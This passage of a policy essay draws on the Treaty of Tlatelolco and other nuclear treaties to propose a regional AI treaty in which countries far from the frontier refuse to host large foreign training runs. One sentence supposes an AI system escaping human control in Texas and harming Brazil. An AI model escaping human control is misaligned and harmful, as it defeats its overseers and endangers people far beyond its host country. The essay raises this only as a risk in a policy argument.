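In a separate protocol to the treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states also promised to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All five had ratified the protocol by 1979. The NPT contains no such promise.

Members could also wait for others to act. The treaty took full effect for a country only when the whole region had joined and the outside powers had ratified the protocols, unless that country waived these conditions. Most countries waived them, but Brazil and Chile did not, so they avoided being bound before their neighbours and the weapon states.

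The treaty did not end nuclear ambitions by itself. Argentina and Brazil built uranium enrichment plants that they kept closed to international inspectors, and the treaty took full effect in both countries only in 1994. By then elected governments had replaced military ones and agreed to inspect each other's sites. Britain admitted in 2003 that ships it sent to the Falklands War had carried nuclear depth charges, though it denied breaching the treaty. It also helped that the United States had little reason to oppose a rule that kept Soviet missiles out of the region.

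Weaker states have had less success when powerful states opposed them. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 75 members, none of which has nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted its first review conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). On 4 December 2026 the members called on those countries to keep their weapons under human control, and agreed on a programme to connect donors with communities harmed by nuclear tests. A leading campaigner said the conference had influenced a new British inquiry into test veterans and wider compensation in France. That would help the victims, but it does not reduce the number of warheads.

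### What countries far from the AI frontier could gain

Countries with no frontier laboratory could write a regional AI treaty along the same lines. Members would refuse to host foreign training runs above an agreed ceiling but could still run ordinary data centres and use permitted models. This would matter most in places like Malaysia and Brazil, where a company might go to escape limits at home. In a protocol, members could ask the United States and China to give notice before cutting off AI services and never to attack or sabotage compliant data centres.

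Such a zone would protect its members less than Tlatelolco does. Removing foreign missiles from a country takes away one reason to attack it, but a system that escaped human control in Texas could harm Brazil even if Brazil had never hosted a training run. The zone would be useful mainly for closing havens and getting promises from the powers that control the chips.

Malawi would give up almost nothing by joining, so it could not expect much in return on its own. Malaysia has more to offer but also more to lose, because data centres bring investment. If Malaysia alone refused a project, the company could go to a neighbour. A regional rule would prevent that, and a waiting clause like Tlatelolco's would stop members from giving up their main source of leverage before the great powers signed the protocol.

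Writing a proposal also lets countries decide what the dispute is about. Abungu and colleagues argue that southern governments have influenced international rules partly by how they described the problem. In disputes over drug patents, these governments argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property, and in 2001 members of the World Trade Organization declared that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting health. In climate talks, many of the same governments said that abandoning fossil fuels would hinder growth. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these governments said the same about giving up highly capable AI.

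If they did, China or any other country that wanted to reject limits could claim to be defending the poor. But Beijing could not easily dismiss a proposal from Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya as an American plan to contain China. The three countries could also choose where to set the ceiling, guarantee their clinics access to permitted models, and make the agreement expire unless members renewed it. In 1995 the NPT's members gave up the power to let their treaty expire, and the weapon states have had less reason to listen to the other members since.
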